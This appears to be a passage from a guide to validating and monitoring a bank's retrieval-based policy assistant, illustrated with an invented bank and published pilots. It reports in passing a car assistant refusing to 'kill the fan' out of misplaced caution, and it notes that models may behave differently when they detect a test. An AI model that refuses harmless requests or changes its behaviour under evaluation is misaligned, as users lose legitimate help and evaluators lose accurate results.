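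The bank could use the same test with staff who did not create the groups. If they can't find the intruder, the group has no clear common feature and the evaluator should split or redefine it. Groups may also need merging. In the car-control tests, a BMW expert read 20 failures from each group and recommended merging several, which left six types. The most common was ignoring part of a request, and a rarer one was refusing a request to "kill the fan", apparently because the word "kill" sounded dangerous.

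When there are thousands of failures, people can check only some of them. Zhang, Wald and colleagues (2025), in *Active Slice Discovery in Large Language Models*, had a program choose which errors a person should label. For several groups of misjudged toxic comments, the program identified the group's members with competitive accuracy using 2% to 10% of the available labels.

**Take three cases from each kind:** the most severe failure, the most typical one, and a near miss, which is a similar question that the system answered correctly. For failures caused by outdated documents, the invented bank might choose:

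| Case | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Most severe | Do payments to this country need a sanctions check? | The assistant relies on last year's list and wrongly says no |
| Most typical | How much to send money abroad? | It answers £20 instead of £25 |
| Near miss | How much to send money within the UK? | The search fetches both fee schedules, and the assistant uses the current one |

The severe case shows how much harm the fault could cause, and the typical case shows what staff would usually see. The near miss helps locate the fault. Here it suggests that the assistant can choose the right schedule when it has both, so the evaluator should check whether the search fetched the current one in the failed cases. ProbeLLM also uses near misses, pairing failures at the edge of a group with the closest correct answers, because a description based on failures alone may exaggerate how far the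 weakness extends.

A near miss may also be a question that the assistant gets wrong on only some runs. *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery* (2026) proposes using the first few runs to learn which kinds of prompt tend to fail, then repeating similar prompts that passed. The evaluator should rerun every near miss before presenting it as a success.

Suppose the 41 material errors fall into 12 kinds. Seven kinds occur 11, 8, 6, 4, 3, 2 and 2 times, and the other five occur once each. The file includes up to three cases of each of the seven recurring kinds. For each of the other five, it includes the single failure and a near miss, so it has at most 31 cases.

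### Looking for gaps

Before finishing the selection, the evaluator can set out the failures in a grid of the four questions against the five topics. Each cell in the invented bank's grid shows the number of failures and the number of tests:

| | Fees | Cards | Lending | Bereavement and powers of attorney | Sanctions and fraud holds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explainability: answer unchanged with every supporting passage deleted | 3 of 80 | 2 of 50 | 4 of 40 | 2 of 20 | 0 of 10 |
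| Model error other than hallucination | 2 of 120 | 3 of 120 | 5 of 120 | 7 of 120 | 14 of 120 |
| Wrongful use: improper request answered | Not tested | 1 of 30 | 5 of 60 | 3 of 50 | 7 of 60 |
| Hallucination | 0 of 120 | 0 of 120 | 1 of 120 | 5 of 120 | 4 of 120 |

Four cells contain no failures, for different reasons. The two zeros for hallucination are fairly reassuring, since 120 tests without a failure suggest a rate below about 2.5%. The zero for explanations about sanctions is not reassuring, because with only ten tests the true rate could be as high as 26%. Sanctions is also the area where the assistant is most likely to know the public law from its training.

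The evaluator never tested wrongful use on fees, perhaps because nobody realized that a question about fees could be improper. A clerk might well ask whether to waive a fee for a particular customer, which is a decision about an individual case. An empty cell can also mean that the combination cannot occur, and the evaluator should then record why. If it can occur, the evaluator needs to run more tests before anyone treats the empty cell as a sign of low risk.

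### Measuring coverage

Coverage is the share of relevant inputs, conditions and kinds of failure that the cases reach. The evaluator tested 19 of the grid's 20 cells (95%) and found failures in 16 (80%). Only the share of cells tested is worth maximising, because the share with failures depends on the system and could range from none for a perfect system to all for a terrible one.

Entropy measures how evenly the failures are spread across kinds. It uses the same formula as semantic entropy, with *p* as each kind's share of the failures. Dividing by the natural logarithm of the number of kinds, as Sorokin and colleagues do with their groups, gives a scale from 0 to 1. For the 41 errors, the result is 2.12/2.48, or 0.85. If one kind had accounted for 30 errors and the other 11 kinds for one each, the result would have been 0.49. A low value means that even a large set of failures may contain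 little variety.

Neither measure covers what the test has missed. For that, the evaluator can use Good–Turing estimation, which statisticians also apply to undiscovered species. The estimate is

*share of further errors that would be of a new kind* ≈ *f*₁ / *n*

where *f*₁ is the number of kinds seen exactly once and *n* is the total number of errors. With 5 such kinds among 41 errors, it is 5/41, or about 12%.

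To see why, imagine that each of the 41 errors in turn had been found last. It would have been a new kind of error only if none of the others was of the same kind. That is true of five of them, so the chance that the next error is of a new kind is about 5 in 41, or 12%. This estimate is rough because there are so few errors, and a standard approximation gives a 95% interval from zero to about 26%. A related formula, Chao's lower bound, estimates that at least *f*₁²/(2*f*₂) kinds have not yet been seen, where *f*₂ is the number of kinds seen exactly twice. Here that is 25/4, or about six.

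Both formulas require that the errors form a random sample and that future errors come from the same mix. This has several consequences:

- Failures from STELLAR or ProbeLLM can't go into the calculation, because those programs choose questions that resemble earlier failures or deliberately avoid them.
- The evaluator has to count the errors before removing near-duplicates. Otherwise, common kinds would look rare and the estimate would be too high.
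- The estimate no longer applies once the bank changes the model, the documents or the range of users.

The 12% estimate applies to additional errors in another test with the same design. It needs a further correction for normal use, because the invented test asked 120 questions on each topic, while staff ask mostly about fees. Each fee error in the test represents about 167 errors a month in normal use, and each sanctions error about 21. Suppose that of the five kinds of error seen once, one concerns fees, one cards, one lending and two sanctions. Together they represent about 396 of the 2,021 errors expected each month. The estimate for normal use is therefore about 20%, or roughly 400 errors a month of kinds the evaluator has never seen.

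The estimate also depends on how finely the evaluator sorts the errors. Merging the 12 kinds into four broad ones might leave none that appeared only once, and the estimate would drop to zero. Treating every error as its own kind would raise it to 100%. Pal, Bhattacharya and Singh (2026) demonstrate the effect in *Blind-Spot Mass* with data from wearable sensors. When they divided 14 activities by sensor tilt and movement intensity into 78 categories, the share of the data in thinly covered categories rose, although the data had not changed. The evaluator should therefore fix the sorting rules before calculating anything, and ideally report the estimate for a coarser and a finer version of them.

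Pal and colleagues also extend the idea to kinds of error that appear too rarely in a test to judge. About 39% of the invented bank's further errors would be of kinds that had appeared fewer than five times or not at all. They also suggest weighting categories by the harm they could cause, which would make a rare sanctions failure count more than a rare mistake about replacement cards.

### Why good coverage can mislead

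No coverage figure guarantees that a system is safe. Every measure depends on categories that someone chose, and a failure outside them does not show up as a gap. A random test can easily miss a rare critical error, even when the grid is full and the Good–Turing estimate is close to zero. An attacker would also look for failures that ordinary questions rarely cause.

The selection of error cases is also easy to manipulate. A project team that wanted approval could fill the cell for sanctions errors with an answer that misstates a document's title and leave out the one that would have released a payment, without changing the coverage figure. The team could also favour faults that are easy to repair. If outdated documents caused all 11 errors of the most common kind, the team could submit those 11 as its error cases, delete the documents and report that every case now passes, even though the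 other 30 errors would remain.

Developers should not choose the error cases, although they can suggest causes. The evaluator should write the selection rules before reading the failures and keep the complete list of failures, so that anyone can compare the severity of the chosen cases with that of the rest. Adding a few failures drawn at random from the unselected ones makes manipulation even harder, because nobody can predict which will be drawn.

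## Deciding on deployment and its conditions

The test results and error cases go to the person or committee with authority to approve the system. There are four possible decisions:

| Decision | When it is suitable |
|---|---|
| Approve | The system meets every pass mark, and the bank can tolerate the remaining failures |
| Approve with limits | The system passes for some topics, users or tasks, and the bank can keep it to those |
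| Send back | The system fails, but the developers can probably repair the fault |
| Reject | The failures are serious and no repair or limit would deal with them, or a simpler method works as well |

### The report and the power to overrule

The evaluator's report has to make sense to people who did not see the tests. According to iason's *Model Risk Management of GenAI Workflows* (2026), a consultancy's summary of work by the Alan Turing Institute, validation reports record findings, limitations and conditions of approval. Ali, Siddiqui and Zahid (2026), in *EnterpriseVal*, propose a more detailed scorecard on which every field is mandatory, including sample sizes and the "binding metric", the measure on which the system did worst relative to its limits. For the invented bank, the report might contain:

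- the recommendation and the finding that decided it
- the scoping document, with exact versions
- each pass mark, with the result, its interval and the number of cases
- the findings on explainability, error, wrongful use and hallucination
- the selected error cases and the complete list of failures
- anything the evaluator could not test, and any conclusion that depends on the vendor's word
- the conditions of approval, each with a responsible person and a date
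- the changes that would require a new evaluation.

The first page should describe the worst failures as well as the averages. A committee that saw only the 4.0% error rate would not know that the assistant had wrongly told a clerk to skip a sanctions check.

The evaluator recommends whether to deploy a system, but someone else usually makes the decision. In SS1/23, the Prudential Regulation Authority (2023) expects validators to advise a separate approval authority, which can be a committee or an individual. That authority can reject a system that passed the evaluation, for example over a legal risk the tests did not cover, or approve one that failed.

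Approving a system that failed a pass mark needs stricter handling. The Prudential Regulation Authority expects exceptions for model use to be temporary and supported by senior management. It also expects validators to have access to the board or its committees so they can raise concerns promptly. If the limits changed after the results were known, Ali and colleagues would record the change as a deviation. The bank should therefore keep its 8% limit rather than raise it to 10%, and record who allowed the system to exceed it.

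Suppose the invented bank's head of branches asks to include bereavement questions despite their 10% error rate. The request might read:

| Entry | Example |
|---|---|
| Finding | 12 of 120 answers contain material errors, against a limit of 8% |
| Evaluator's recommendation | Exclude the topic |
| Proposed exception | Include it for 90 days |
| Reason | The bereavement team cannot keep up with calls from branches |
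| Extra control | A specialist reads every answer before a clerk acts on it |
| Who decides | The risk committee, with the chief risk officer's written support |
| Expiry | The topic switches off automatically after 90 days |

The committee refuses the exception. Specialists would need about 333 hours a month to read 5,000 answers at four minutes each, and the exception was requested because they are already too busy. Without this extra control, the exception would expose customers to the errors that the limit was meant to prevent.

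### The decision on the policy assistant

The assistant met the overall pass mark (5.6% against 6%) but failed the 8% topic limit on bereavement and powers of attorney (10%) and on sanctions and fraud holds (15%). The evaluator therefore recommends approving it only for fees, cards and lending. These topics make up 85% of questions, so their weighted error rate is

(0.40 × 1.7% + 0.25 × 2.5% + 0.20 × 5.0%) / 0.85 ≈ 2.7%

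with a 95% interval from about 1.1% to 4.3%. Excluding the other two topics removes 15% of the questions but 43% of the expected material errors, which fall from 2,021 a month to 1,146. If clerks still caught 65% of them, about 400 wrong answers a month would affect customers.

The 2.7% is probably a little too low because the evaluator chose the topics after seeing their results. The main doubt is lending, where 6 errors in 120 answers mean the true error rate could be as high as about 10.5%, which is above the topic limit. The evaluator also never tested improper requests about fees, so that test has to happen before launch.

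Excluding the two topics helps only if the assistant refuses questions about them. Staff ask 7,500 such questions a month, and many will not contain an obvious word such as "bereavement" or "sanctions". A clerk might type "Can her son sign for her?" or ask what it costs to close a late customer's account, which is a question about both fees and bereavement. The evaluator should test the assistant with questions like these, and with abbreviations, questions in Welsh and follow-up questions. Marking is quick because the evaluator only has to check whether the assistant answered.

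In the first test of the block, the invented assistant answers 9 of 600 questions on the excluded topics. The developers change the filter, and the evaluator collects 600 new questions, 300 on each topic. The assistant refuses them all. By the rule of three, up to 1% of questions on each topic could still get through, or 75 a month in total. At the error rates measured earlier, about nine of those 75 answers would be materially wrong.

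The new filter could also block proper questions or change other answers. It refuses 4 of 400 questions on the approved topics, which would mean about 425 needless refusals a month. The evaluator reruns a sample of the original questions and finds no other change beyond the usual variation between runs.

The bank still has to answer the 7,500 excluded questions. If clerks who search the policies themselves misread more than 10% of the bereavement rules, blocking the assistant would make the service worse. The refusal message therefore gives the specialist team's number, and the bank checks that the team can take the calls. The committee approves the assistant on the three topics for six months, subject to the fee test and monitoring.

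### A bank pilot without sample sizes

Ali and colleagues turn results into decisions with two limits for each metric. The outer limit is the minimum acceptable level. The inner limit is the level at which the bank could expand the use without extra controls. The decision depends on the less favourable end of each metric's interval:

- If any metric misses its outer limit, the decision is "reject".
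- If all metrics meet their outer limits but any misses its inner limit, the decision is "conditional". The bank can deploy the system with closer review or a narrower scope, and sets a date for reaching the inner limit.
- If every metric meets its inner limit, the decision is "scale".

A strong result on one metric cannot make up for a weak result on another. This protects the bank, but it also makes a good system more likely to fail as the bank adds metrics. A system with a 95% chance of passing each of six independent metrics would pass all six only about 74% of the time.

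The innovation team of a large international bank tried the framework on three workflows:

| Workflow | Metrics with limits | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Judging whether the bank's internal controls meet its standards | Key points, irrelevance, hallucination, policy checks, success on four attempts in a row | Grading in progress |
| Drafting sections of credit memos, with citations | Citations, key points, irrelevance, hallucination, policy checks | Graded by people |
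| Rewriting internal procedures in a standard form | Time saved | Estimated by the procedures' owners |

The original design for the first workflow had the model score its own hallucinations. Writing down the plan exposed this flaw before any grading began.

For the credit memos, people graded drafts by two models:

| Metric | Outer limit | Inner limit | Gemini 2.5 | Llama 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
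| Cited passages that the draft used | Over 65% | Over 70% | 88% | 76% |
| Key points included | Over 50% | Over 55% | 99% | 96% |
| Irrelevant sentences | Under 50% | Under 55% | 23% | 28% |
| Unsupported sentences (hallucination) | Under 10% | Under 5% | 1.6% | 3.2% |
| Policy warnings that were right | Over 75% | Over 80% | 98% | 93% |
| Policy breaches that the check found | Over 75% | Over 80% | 80% | 95% |

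The inner limit for irrelevant sentences is looser than the outer one, a mistake that Ali and colleagues pointed out but did not correct. At face value, the results put Llama 4 in "scale" and Gemini 2.5 in "conditional", because a result of exactly 80% does not count as over 80%. But the pilot did not record sample sizes, intervals or how far the graders agreed. Ali and colleagues acknowledge that these decisions only illustrate how the framework's rule works, since the rule requires the intervals.

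It is still possible to calculate how many cases each result would have needed. The figures below use Wilson intervals and treat the cases as independent:

| Conclusion | Observed | Cases needed |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 used over 70% of the passages it cited | 88% | About 25 |
| Llama 4 used over 70% of the passages it cited | 76% | About 225 |
| Under 5% of Gemini 2.5's sentences were unsupported | 1.6% | About 160 |
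| Under 5% of Llama 4's sentences were unsupported | 3.2% | About 560 |
| The check found over 75% of policy breaches in Gemini 2.5's drafts | 80% | About 290 |

The result for Gemini 2.5's citations would hold with almost any reasonable sample. The hallucination results need more caution because sentences in the same memo tend to share faults, so the required sample is larger than calculated. The last result is the weakest because it counts only breaches in the drafts, and collecting 290 of those could take very many memos. With fewer breaches, the interval would extend below the outer limit and above the inner one. The framework would then require more cases instead of a decision.

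Ali and colleagues also combine the metrics into an index for ranking systems, but the ranking depends on how the metrics are weighted, so better records would not settle which model to choose. Llama 4 leads Gemini 2.5 by 2.59 to 2.45 when every metric has the same weight, but Gemini 2.5 leads by 2.62 to 2.37 when hallucination and citations count for more. The pilot also did not document whether both models ran under the same conditions, so the differences in their scores may not come from the models.

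In the third workflow, the owners estimated that rewriting a procedure by hand took 27.4 hours on average. Correcting a draft from the second version of the system took an estimated 2.9 hours, based on seven of the ten procedures. Nobody graded whether the drafts were faithful to the originals, so a draft that dropped a regulatory step would have counted as time saved.

The choice of metrics matters just as much in sanctions screening. *Generative artificial intelligence in model risk management* reports that a language model designed to reduce alerts improved precision, the share of alerts that are right. Precision can rise even if the model dismisses real matches, so a bank would also need to know how many it dismissed.

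### How much testing can settle before deployment

Breeden argues that continuous monitoring should be the main control on language models, because a test only shows how a model behaves at one point in time, and users will later ask questions that nobody anticipated. Models may also respond differently when they detect a test. Bhattacharyya and colleagues still require validation before deployment. In their framework, approval depends on independent tests, the presence of the required controls and a concrete monitoring plan. Monitoring is then used to detect deterioration.

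The two positions are closer than they first appear. Breeden still calls validation before deployment "a critical step" and considers RAG systems better suited to it, because their answers can be compared with source documents. The argument that language models keep learning from new data after validation only partly applies to the policy assistant. Its model stays the same until the vendor changes it, but the documents and the questions do change. Breeden's company also sells AI monitoring.

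*Do banks still need to validate GenAI models?*, a comment article on Risk.net, reports that most banks skipped validation of Microsoft Copilot by classifying it as a productivity tool, while Bank of America and Goldman Sachs validated such tools by default. An AI head at a large bank told the site, "You cannot validate a foundation model." Krishan Kumar Sharma, a model risk leader at Citi, agrees that the underlying models are hard to validate but wants banks to identify risks such as hallucination by validating the applications built on these models.

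Sharma's distinction answers much of the objection. A bank can test a policy assistant on five topics, even though it can't test everything that staff might ask a general-purpose assistant to do. *Managing the Model Risks of Generative AI Productivity Tools in Banking* (2025) describes a validation of more than a thousand outputs, in which other language models generated test data and graded the results, and experts reviewed them. This is evidence that banks can do such validation on a useful scale, but it doesn't show that validation catches every important fault.

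Suppose the bank in the invented example had launched all five topics without a test and had people mark 400 random answers a month. About 20 of those answers would concern sanctions or fraud holds, and three of those would contain material errors. The bank might need a month or two to recognise the weakness, and until then staff would receive 375 wrong answers a month on the topic. The test before launch found the problem without affecting any customers.

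Monitoring is better than testing at finding rare faults. A fault that affected one answer in 10,000 would probably not appear in a 600-question test, but it would occur about five times a month in use, and a clerk might report one of them.

The bank therefore needs validation before deployment wherever a mistake could be irreversible, because monitoring finds a harmful answer only after someone has received it. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), which excludes generative AI, allows that an urgent business need may justify using a model before validation is complete, with limits or closer monitoring. Such early use would be reasonable for the assistant's answers about fees, where the bank can refund a customer, but not for its answers about sanctions.

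### Monitoring after launch

Bhattacharyya and colleagues expect a monitoring plan to set the frequency, the measures, their limits and the response to poor results. The invented bank's plan includes:

| Measure | How the bank collects it | Limit | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Material errors | People mark 400 random answers a month | More than 20 errors | Investigate, and suspend the assistant if it happens two months in a row |
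| Errors by topic | The same answers, combined over four months | 8% | Block the topic |
| Critical errors | Any source | One | Block the topic the same day |
| Answers on excluded topics | A program searches the log, and people check what it finds | One | Repair the filter and test it again |
| Improper requests answered | People read a sample of the log | 8% of improper requests | Repair the filter and remind staff of the rules |
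| Errors that clerks catch | Planted errors in simulated enquiries every three months | Under 50% | Change the training or the review |

The limit of 20 errors allows for chance variation. If the true error rate stayed at 2.7%, a monthly sample of 400 answers would contain more than 20 errors less than 1% of the time. If the rate rose to 6%, the sample would exceed the limit about three-quarters of the time. Four months of sampling would include about 376 lending answers. If 5% of those contained errors, the upper end of the interval would be about 7.7%, which would largely settle the doubt about lending.

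The bank should also read answers that clerks or an automated grader have flagged, but it must keep these out of the random sample. User reports help the bank find new kinds of failure but are a poor measure of how common failures are. If clerks caught 65% of the 1,146 monthly errors and reported half of those, they would send about 370 reports a month. If that number fell to 200, the assistant might have improved, or the clerks might have stopped checking. The planted errors help the bank tell which happened. Ali and colleagues suspect that reviewers catch fewer than 70% of the errors in fluent drafts with citations, and that the share falls as models improve, but they have not yet tested either idea.

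A limit has little effect if nobody is willing to switch the system off. Breeden warns that a company without a fallback will tend to keep using a system it knows is malfunctioning. The fallback also has to be ready at short notice, so Breeden recommends keeping a simpler alternative in use for a small share of tasks. The bank could send 2% of questions, or 850 a month, to its plain document search. Staff would stay familiar with the search, and the bank could keep comparing the two tools.

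### Changes that require a new evaluation

An approval applies to the version that the evaluator tested. Ali and colleagues treat any change to the system as a reason to evaluate it again, including a change to the way people review its outputs. iason likewise counts updates to prompts, document stores, vendor interfaces and safeguards as model changes. Taken literally, this could require a full evaluation every time the bank corrected a typing error in a policy. The Prudential Regulation Authority, like Zhou's framework, more practically matches the extent of the review to the importance of the change:

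| Change | Minimum response at the invented bank |
|---|---|
| New model version | Repeat the full evaluation with fresh questions |
| New prompt, filter or search settings | Repeat the regression tests, the scope test and the test of blocked topics, then do more if the answers have changed |
| Routine update to a document | Remove the old version and rerun the questions that depend on it |
| Policies on a new subject | Treat the subject as a new topic, with its own questions and pass mark |
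| New group of staff | Collect their questions and test how well they catch errors |
| Direct use by customers | Write a new scoping document and repeat the full evaluation |

The evaluator should decide which row applies. Many small changes can also add up to a different system, so the bank needs a regular review even if no single change seems important. The Prudential Regulation Authority expects periodic revalidation, usually in less detail than the first validation.

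Repeating earlier questions can reveal an unannounced vendor change after launch as well as during the test. The bank can ask the same 50 questions every week. It would treat a clear shift in the answers as a new model version until the vendor explained it.

Restoring a blocked topic is also a change. If the developers repair the bereavement answers, the evaluator must ask the repaired version 120 new questions on that topic, and the bank can lift the block only if no more than nine answers contain material errors. The bank must then recalculate the overall error rate with bereavement included.
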